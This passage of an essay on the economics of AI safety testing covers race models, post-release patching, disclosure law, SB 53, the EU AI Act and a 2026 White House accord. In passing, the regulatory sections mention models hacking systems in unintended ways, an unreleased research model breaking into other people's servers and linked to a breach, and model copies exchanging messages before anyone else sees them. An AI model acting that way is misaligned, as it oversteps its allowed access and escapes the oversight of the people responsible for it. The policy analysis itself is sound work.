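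Safety effort is fixed in this model, so the model is only an indirect guide to testing. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but the labs respond by racing faster, and it falls only to 66%. Better tests could likewise lose some of their benefit if developers used the added confidence to launch sooner. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

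### When rivals hold back

Competing firms can have reason to wait for safety research instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome in the main analysis is that both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and firms that are level with each other wait for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

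In this argument, firms hold back without government enforcement because a firm that sped up would increase its own risk of ruin and might set off a race that left it worse off. But the argument covers only harm that could destroy the developer. A leak of customers' account details would not end a large AI company's profits, so fear of disaster gives the company little reason to spend another week testing for flaws that could cause such a leak.

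The two theoretical models differ on how information affects risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable anyone is, while Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until launch. The results differ probably because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, and a firm that can build a secret lead has more to gain by abandoning restraint. Developers release language models every few weeks and watch one another closely, which is more like the second case, although they also keep stronger models private.

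There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

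The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the findings need to be replicated. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer that skips a test mostly puts other people at risk.

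### Selling first and fixing later

A carmaker that finds a fault after selling a million cars has to repair them all, which costs $100 million at $100 each. A software company writes one patch, which costs about the same for ten thousand users as for a hundred million.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models how the ability to patch software after release affects when a company launches it. Because the cost of a patch is largely fixed, a company with a larger market has more reason to release early with more bugs and fix them later. In the paper's comparison, market size has no such effect on the quality of physical goods. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users is an extreme case of a company with a large market.

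In their model, a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because users gain from having the product sooner and the company can't charge them for all of that gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second company and found that the one whose product was worth more to customers entered earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and then spent more on patches.

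In the invented example, this is a good defence of a short test if the developer could detect the flaw and patch it within days of launch. The harm might then be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Another week of testing would avert only $6 million of harm on average and cost $20 million, so launching would be right for society as well. But if a fraudster had already used the flaw to copy the bank's account records, a patch would recover none of them, and the original figures would still apply.

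AI companies usually run their models on their own computers, so they deal with more of the consequences of a defect than a company whose customers install its software. But *Patching the Cloud*, a research note on software that vendors run for their customers, finds in a model of release dates that a hosting vendor does best by releasing earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers install the software, and by fixing a smaller proportion of them. Raising a developer's share of the harm may therefore do less to encourage testing than the simple inequality implies, if the same change also makes early release more attractive.

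Patching a language model is also less predictable than patching ordinary software, because a quick change to the system prompt may leave the underlying behaviour unchanged. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment disrupts the businesses that rely on a model. The option to patch later is therefore a better excuse for releasing early when the flaw is in the product around the model than when it is in the model itself.

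Other companies also affect how quickly a vendor repairs a flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found that when several vendors' products shared a flaw, the time a vendor took to patch it depended on both affected rivals and affected vendors in other markets. An attack on one developer's language model often works on another's, so developers may face similar pressures, though nobody has measured this.

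### Buyers who can't tell a tested model from an untested one

Developers could recover the cost of careful testing if customers could recognise it and would pay more for it. A bank choosing a model can compare prices, speed and published scores, but it can't easily tell whether a supplier spent three weeks or three days looking for dangerous behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this information private, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons.

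Suppose a thorough test costs a supplier $1 million, and a bank would pay $3 million more for a model that had passed one. If every supplier claims to have tested thoroughly but only half did, and the bank can't tell which, it will pay at most $1.5 million extra. An honest supplier then makes $0.5 million after paying for the test, while a dishonest one keeps the full $1.5 million. As more suppliers notice this and stop testing, the extra payment falls. Once fewer than a third still test, those that do lose money on it.

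Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after defective used cars that buyers can't distinguish from good ones. Outside audits and detailed system cards can reduce it by giving the bank something to check. The bank can also run its own tests, but these mostly show how the finished chatbot behaves. The bank can't learn from them whether a flaw appeared halfway through training or whether the supplier ignored a warning.

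### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

A supplier and its customers can each leave safety work to the other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. In the paper, safety investment means collecting data, for example by red teaming, and training the language model on it, which is close to testing but not the same.

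The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Firms that use a language model lose money through fines or lost reputation when it causes accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. More training data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. The model's provider doesn't pay for the accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a model that saves the firms money.

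The provider may invest too little because the fee returns only part of those savings. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and has enough bargaining power to get half of what each firm gains. Suppose also that its general training data are less useful for a firm's particular task than the firm's own data, and that Tsoy's parameter for this is 0.5. If the firms also do some training of their own, then under the formulas the provider invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates separately.

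In that case the finished chatbots are no less safe, because the firms make up the difference and reach the same total whatever the provider does. But the industry wastes money, since each firm repeats work that the provider could have done once. The provider's low investment reduces safety only when the firms add nothing. Missing tests may be harder to make up for, because a bank often can't run the ones its supplier skipped. It can attack its own chatbot, but it can't search the supplier's training records or examine the checkpoints.

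Competition, however, pushes the firms to invest more in safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from other agencies. Because it ignores its rivals' loss, it invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately similar services and their accident costs halve when safety data double, they aim for about one and a half times the amount that would maximise industry profit.

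In the same example, the companies still invest about 3% less than the amount that would maximise the combined economic gains of companies and consumers. This measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety, because it also reduces each company's profits and therefore the amount it gains from avoiding accidents.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and it assumes that the firms are alike and none can use AI to drive the others out of business. The results therefore apply to bad advice from the bank's chatbot, not to whether its supplier tests if the model will help with biological weapons. In the model, when firms can switch to another provider, fees fall but investment in safety stays the same. If the firms build on open weights instead, total investment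 is generally lower, because they no longer share the benefit of a provider's continuing work.

### The commercial case for testing

Developers also have selfish reasons to test. In the first version of the example, the developer expected to save $12 million by spending $20 million on the extra week. Suppose that if the flaw were discovered after launch, the developer would have to withdraw the model at a cost of $300 million in refunds, engineering work and lost sales. The extra week has a 3% chance of preventing this, which is worth $9 million. Suppose also that a thorough test report raises the developer's chance of winning business contracts worth $500 million in profit by 2 percentage points, which is worth $10 million. With these two benefits, the week is worth $31 million to the developer, which is more than it costs, so the developer runs the tests.

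Business customers may be the strongest of these influences. A bank, for example, must answer to regulators and its own customers, and it loses money when its chatbot fails. It can refuse to sign a contract without a test report, ask for the right to run its own tests, or buy from a competitor. A few hundred large customers making these demands could influence a developer more than millions of individual users who will never read a system card.

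Skipping tests can also damage a developer's reputation if people find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a team that ignores precautions may be caught, and then nobody adopts its product. Suppose a careless team works one and a half times as fast as a careful rival and the market divides in proportion to speed. If it isn't caught, the careless team gets 60% of the market, instead of the 50% it would get by being careful. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, it would do better to be careful if its chance of exposure is more than one in six.

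netwars' *The Sutton effect* (2026), a commentary on computer security, observes that a data breach or botched update can lower a company's share price, but that the price often seems to have recovered a year later. Meanwhile, customers may have spent hours replacing credit cards and checking their credit reports. According to the article, many companies also see security as a cost with no return, because people notice only the failures. Similarly, a manager can more easily show that a launch came a week early than that a test prevented a disaster.

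Some developers also have little reason to fear an expensive recall. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and a developer that releases open weights can't recall them.

Developers would run many tests even if they cared only about sales, because the tests improve the product whether or not they prevent an accident. For example, a test that catches false claims about blocked cards makes the bank's chatbot better at its job. Developers can also use the test transcripts to find where the chatbot is slow or unhelpful, and turn the failures into training examples.

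OpenAI gave up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results, but it also reportedly gave some testers days instead of months to do their work. A company can do both without changing its values, because the cost of delay and the harm it expects to suffer differ between launches.

### Which tests are likely to survive

No public data show how developers divide their budgets among tests or which tests they drop first when time is short. The following predictions are inferences from the incentives above.

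| Test | Commercial reasons to run it | Commercial reasons to cut it | Likely result under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B tests and user studies | Higher sales and satisfaction | Few | Survive |
| Red teaming of the finished product | Business customers can see failures and demand fixes | Slow, and a patch may be cheap | Survives where customers ask for it |
| Monitoring after release | Finds faults to patch and delays no launch | Little reward for finding harm to outsiders | Replaces some testing before release |
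| Model-level tests for dangerous capabilities | Fear of a disaster that would ruin the developer | Most victims would be outsiders, and customers can't see the benefit | Cut early unless something else protects them |
| Tests before internal use | Protect the developer's own systems | No customer sees them, and they slow research | Weak |
| Third-party audits | Give buyers evidence they can trust | Take time and expose secrets | Shortened or narrowed |

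Commercial pressure should lead developers to keep tests that raise quality or sales and to cut tests for harm to outsiders first. The GPT-4o update fits this prediction, since it went through A/B tests but no launch test for flattery. Outside testers' complaints that their access was too short also fit.

Developers appear to skip tests for dangerous capabilities least often, although most of the people these tests protect are outsiders. The companies have publicly promised to run them, and governments watch for them. Developers may also fear, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that a catastrophe would destroy their own business. These reasons to test don't apply to less dramatic harms to outsiders, such as more convincing fraud. OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk is consistent with this.

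## When a developer is better off not knowing, and how law changes that

Testing takes a developer time and money, but the result can be a bigger burden. If a bank has a report showing that its chatbot falsely tells customers it has blocked their cards, the bank must fix the chatbot, delay the launch or go ahead knowing about the fault. If nobody runs the test, the bank can launch and truthfully say it didn't know. Economists use the term "strategic ignorance" for avoiding information because having it would be a burden.

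### What a bad result sets off

A test result can become evidence in court. For example, the Raines' complaint against OpenAI relies partly on results from the company's own testing and monitoring. In many American states, a jury can also award punitive damages if a company knew about a danger and sold the product anyway.

A test result can also require a developer to act on an earlier promise. Developers' safety frameworks often contain if-then commitments to add certain safeguards or pause if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra, for example, required stronger safeguards and slowed the release. If such safeguards cost $50 million and a test has a 20% chance of showing that the model needs them, running the test costs the developer an expected $10 million on top of the price of the test.

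A developer can remove this incentive by reversing the promise, so that the safeguards apply unless tests show they are unnecessary. Several companies did roughly this in 2025 with their safeguards against biological weapons. In the example, the developer now pays $50 million if it doesn't test and an expected $10 million if it does. But the reversed promise also rewards weak tests, because a test that misses the ability saves the developer the same $50 million, so someone independent has to check that the testers tried hard enough.

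The law may require a developer to report what it finds. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by choosing not to learn anything. A published warning can also show a rival how far the developer has got.

### How a duty to disclose can stop testing

Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is sound and 40 if it is flawed, and the two are equally likely. The seller doesn't know whether the product is flawed, but can find out for 10 and can prove the result to buyers.

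If disclosure is voluntary, a seller that tests can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Buyers might at first pay 70, the average value, for a product whose seller says nothing. A seller that tests could then sell a sound product for 100 and a flawed one for 70, earning 85 on average, or 75 after paying for the test. This is more than the 70 it would earn without testing, so every seller tests, and only those with flawed products say nothing. Once buyers realize this, they pay a silent seller only 40, the value of a flawed product.

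Now suppose the law requires sellers to disclose every result but doesn't require them to test. Buyers then know that a seller that reports nothing hasn't tested, so they pay 70. A seller that tests gets 100 or 40, which also averages 70, so on average it is worse off by the 10 it spent on testing.

| Average earnings | Without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | 40 | 60 |
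| Every result must be disclosed | 70 | 60 |

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called this pattern paradoxical: a seller tests and discloses when disclosure is voluntary, but does neither when it is mandatory. Their analysis assumed that testing was free. The example adds a cost because, with a free test, a seller under mandatory disclosure would earn 70 whether or not it tested. Sellers also earn more under mandatory disclosure, 70 instead of 60, because they can skip the test without arousing suspicion.

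Less testing isn't always a loss to society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished mere foreknowledge from information that can raise a product's value. The test in the example provides only foreknowledge, since it changes what buyers pay but doesn't improve the product. But if the seller can repair a flaw for 20 before the sale, every tested product will be worth 100. The test and the occasional repair cost 20 on average, so the seller keeps 80 and will test even if it has to disclose the result. Shavell concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, and that voluntary disclosure gives them too much reason to investigate.

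This is a good objection to the idea that disclosure duties always discourage testing, but it depends on repairs being cheap and buyers caring about the flaw. If the repair costs more than 40, the seller in the example no longer tests. And a bank may pay just as much for a model that helps criminals write fraudulent letters to another bank's customers, in which case its developer would earn nothing extra by finding and fixing that flaw.

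Buyers also can't always tell why a seller is silent. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that each make a different product and face their own cost of learning how much harm it would cause. Consumers know the average risk of these products, but they can't see whether a particular firm has investigated. A firm that has a result can prove it. The main analysis assumes that firms don't have to compensate anyone for harm.

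Suppose half the sellers in the example can test at a cost of 10 and the other half can't test at all. Those that can test do so, and half of them find a flaw and keep quiet. Of the sellers that say nothing, two-thirds haven't tested and have products worth 70 on average, while one-third have flawed products worth 40. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average value of 60, and a seller that knows its product is flawed gets 20 more than the product is worth.

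Polinsky and Shavell found that firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can profit from good news and conceal bad news. When disclosure is mandatory, firms learn less, but consumers see everything the firms learn. Either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which one is. Firms still do some testing under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can choose a better price. In one version of their model, the firm gains half of what the information is worth to society, so it skips any test that costs more than that, including some that are worth more to society than they cost.

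A duty to disclose therefore works best with a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms found out, but doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A law listing required tests for language models would have the same weakness. In early 2025, it would probably have required tests related to biological weapons but not tests for flattery.

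Developers may also have suspicions before they test. According to its abstract, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers before investigating. A developer whose staff suspect a fault has more reason not to test for it than one whose staff suspect nothing.

Hidden testing can help the decision maker as well as the tester. Herresthal compared hidden tests, whose results the tester may keep secret, with tests that a more cautious decision maker can observe. If the decision maker is inclined to keep the product, hidden testing helps both sides when they disagree enough about safety, but it helps the tester and hurts the decision maker when they disagree less. A regulator that demands to see every experiment could therefore learn less than one that allows hidden tests.

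### When a warning speeds up a rival

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Companies learned from this that they needed to patch their systems, but competitors also learned that someone had built a model capable of finding those flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models what happens when one announcement reaches both audiences.

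In the model, laboratory A may have proof that its AI has a dangerous capability, and only A knows whether its research is advanced. If A has proof, it decides whether to publish a warning, which takes resources to prepare. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger. Laboratory B sees whether A has warned, then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up.

If laboratory A shares proof of danger, its rival B has a reason to be careful. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so the warning is also evidence that A has a lead worth chasing. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose more when a rival chases them.

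Suppose 60% of laboratories with proof of a danger are advanced, and B gains from speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced exceeds 50%. A loses 4 from a chase if it is advanced and 2 if it isn't, and the cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The table uses Ding's formulas to show the effect of a government subsidy that raises a warning's value to A from 4 to 6.

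| Given proof of a danger | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10% | 15% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 15% | 22.5% |
| Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |

The subsidy produces 50% more warnings, but B speeds up more than twice as often overall. An official who checked only how accurate the warnings were and what kind of laboratory issued them would see no change.

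A confidential reporting channel can help because it makes B less likely to speed up after each public warning. Voluntary warnings make everyone safer on balance if A's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. In that case, A would stay silent if it expected B's response to add more danger than the warning removed. But a subsidy or other outside reward can lead A to issue warnings that raise the overall risk.

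Laboratory A already has its proof, so Ding's model explains why a developer might hide a result rather than why it might avoid a test. The example can be extended to testing by supposing that the law forced A to publish every dangerous finding. B would then speed up each time. Without the subsidy, an advanced A would gain 4 from the warning, lose 4 from B speeding up and still have to pay for the report, so it would do better not to test.

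It is unclear how strongly real warnings affect rivals. Ding writes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark results with the warning, so competitors didn't have to guess how capable the model was. But rivals do react to signs of progress. OpenAI reported that it began work on a famous mathematics problem, Navier–Stokes, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

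### Investigations that leave no report

Computer security provides more direct evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses findings. After a data breach, a company often hires investigators through its lawyers so that it can claim the findings are legally privileged and keep them out of court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, and limited who inside the company could see the conclusions. Lawyers worry because a court can order a company to hand over such a report, as happened to Capital One.

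These companies knew something was wrong because they had already suffered a breach, but they could still avoid a written account of the cause. An AI developer's lawyers might also advise against writing down why a model failed a safety test, which would make the fault harder for the next team to fix.

Insurers could give companies a reason to investigate failures, because insurers pay the claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim over an AI agent. A company that refused to write one would then risk losing its payout. The lead author works for an AI insurer, which has a commercial interest in such reports, but the incentive is sound.

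### Whether ignorance is a defence

A company has less reason to stay ignorant if a court can punish it for failing to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held that makers of asbestos insulation had a duty to keep up with scientific knowledge and test their products. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a developer that skipped an obvious test. The Raines fault OpenAI for testing too little in long conversations, and they also cite the results the company had.

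How much this helps depends on the size of the penalties and on whether the developer can fix what it finds. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaw does harm, a court awards $100 million against a developer that never tested and $300 million against one that knew and launched anyway. Ignorance then costs an expected $10 million. Suppose also that a test always finds the flaw, that the developer can fix it with probability f, and that it will launch either way. Testing then costs it an expected

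$30 million × (1 − f),

leaving aside the price of the test. Testing is cheaper than ignorance only if f is more than two-thirds. If the court awarded $250 million for failing to test, f would have to be only more than one-sixth. A developer that is willing to cancel a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, avoids the $300 million but gives up the sales.

Under a negligence standard, a company pays only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms in their model take the required care and pay nothing, so they still have reasons to avoid information. But the model concerns care in making the product. If a court treats testing as part of that care, as in *Borel*, the company has a reason to learn more.

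Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In the economic model, customers then receive full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The company still wants to know the risk because it will pay for the harm. This works only if the company can afford to pay and victims can trace the harm to it. Tracing is hard when the harm comes from a fraudulent letter written with a language model.

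Developers also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 did worse than its predecessor on several measures, and Anthropic withdrew its milder account of its cybersecurity incidents. This fits the version of the example in which disclosure is voluntary and buyers assume the worst about a silent seller. But these disclosures are weak evidence that developers look hard for bad results, because outsiders see only the results that someone looked for and then published.

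Nobody has shown that an AI developer avoided a particular test to remain ignorant. The reasons to suspect it come from economic theory and from behaviour in other industries. OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy looks more like an oversight.

### What current rules demand

Three sets of rules now apply to the largest developers, and they differ most in who checks compliance.

| Rules | Binding? | Who checks | Penalty |
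|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | No, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the Act | The AI Office | None of its own |
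| White House accord | No | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board | None |

#### California

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties:

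- publish a framework for managing severe risks
- publish a report before making a new model available to others
- send the state assessments of catastrophic risk
- report critical safety incidents

SB 53 imposes a duty to disclose but only a loose duty to test. A developer must explain how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and must then follow its own framework. It chooses which tests to promise, though it can't quietly drop one later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. Tests can therefore change faster than a legislature could rewrite them, but a company with a thin framework can comply by running thin tests. The California Legislature accepted in the bill's findings that safety would depend partly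 on developers taking due care (*California SB 53*, 2025).

Every three months, the law also normally requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. On its own, this would give developers a reason not to assess that risk, but they also have to explain in their frameworks how they assess it. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so, like the confidential channel in Ding's model, they shouldn't show rivals how advanced a developer's unreleased models are.

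SB 53 doesn't cover most of the faults in the bank's chatbot. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. False claims about blocked cards fall well short of that. A critical safety incident usually has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so even a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The law's computing-power threshold leaves another gap, because a developer can stay below it by training a dangerous model more efficiently.

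Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also recommend that California strengthen its evaluation capacity, since the state can hardly verify a company's claims without people who understand the tests.

#### The European Union

EU law requires testing more directly. Under the AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model and test it adversarially. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties.

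Developers that sign the code of practice promise to run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full evaluation before release. They also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work.

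How far these duties apply before release is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. On one reading, this exemption covers the experiments that led to the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an unreleased research model. On another, the developer of a systemic-risk model has to manage its risks throughout its life, which begins at the start of the main training run under the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

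The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". A lawyer could argue that a test falls into this category once the model starts breaking into other people's servers, but the Act's definition describes planned trials, which makes the argument harder. The exemption gives developers less protection for experiments on a model that customers already use, such as further hacking tests after release.

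The theory of disclosure gives a reason to keep some exemption, because developers might run fewer experiments if every worrying laboratory result created legal duties. This is a reason to protect what a developer learns, but not to exempt the harm that an experiment does to outsiders. A narrower rule could leave ordinary results confidential while requiring secure test environments and prompt reports of any escape.

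#### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, including checking whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It also promises that an internal team will check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

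Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that a company can break it without legal consequences. The accord leaves room for a stronger version, with a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. They quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

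The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

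These deadlines require a company to hire an auditor but not to finish an audit, as Stan points out. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet the deadline and release several models before the auditor reports. Each company also chooses its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. Still, the accord covers training, where California's law requires little and it is uncertain how far EU law applies. An auditor who examined those controls seriously might notice copies of a model exchanging messages before they reached anyone else's servers.

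### The stages that remain optional

The rules focus on the model and its developer. A bank that connects a model to its customers' accounts has no general duty under SB 53 or the accord to red-team the resulting system. The EU has stricter requirements for AI systems with uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing loan applicants, but these usually don't cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Banking, privacy and consumer law still apply to the bank, but they mostly penalise it for leaking data or making false statements rather than for failing to test.

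Tests with users are also largely voluntary. None of the three sets of rules requires an A/B test, a replay of old conversations or a staged release for every new model. Developers must report the most serious incidents after release, but a fault that misleads a thousand customers may not qualify.

Outside audits are optional in most cases. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose the extent to which third parties took part in assessing a new model, but it can comply by reporting that none did. The EU code goes further for its signatories. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require leading developers to admit embedded evaluators, and that OpenAI backs it. Developers can currently withdraw permission for such evaluators.

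### Insurers and a proposed standards body

An insurer can make a company test its system even if the law doesn't change. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about a system's safeguards, require red teaming and use the results to set premiums. If the bank pays more to insure an untested chatbot, staying silent costs money again, as it does when disclosure is voluntary and buyers are suspicious.

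Most insurers aren't doing this yet. Trout and colleagues find that much of the risk from AI agents falls under general policies that don't mention AI or include a charge for it, and that some insurers have begun to exclude it. They also estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses too concentrated to cover, such as those caused by a failure at the model's supplier. A bank's insurer could then reward the bank for testing its own filters and tools without covering flaws in the underlying model, which the bank is least able to test.

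Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks to a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Elon Musk has separately suggested that AI companies test one another's models. Competitors would have the skill to run these tests, but they would learn how advanced each other's models were, and each would gain from delaying a rival's launch.

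Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including an obligation for companies to fix those faults. FINRA, which a federal regulator oversees, can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. If an AI standards body lacked similar powers, a developer could still release a model that failed its tests.
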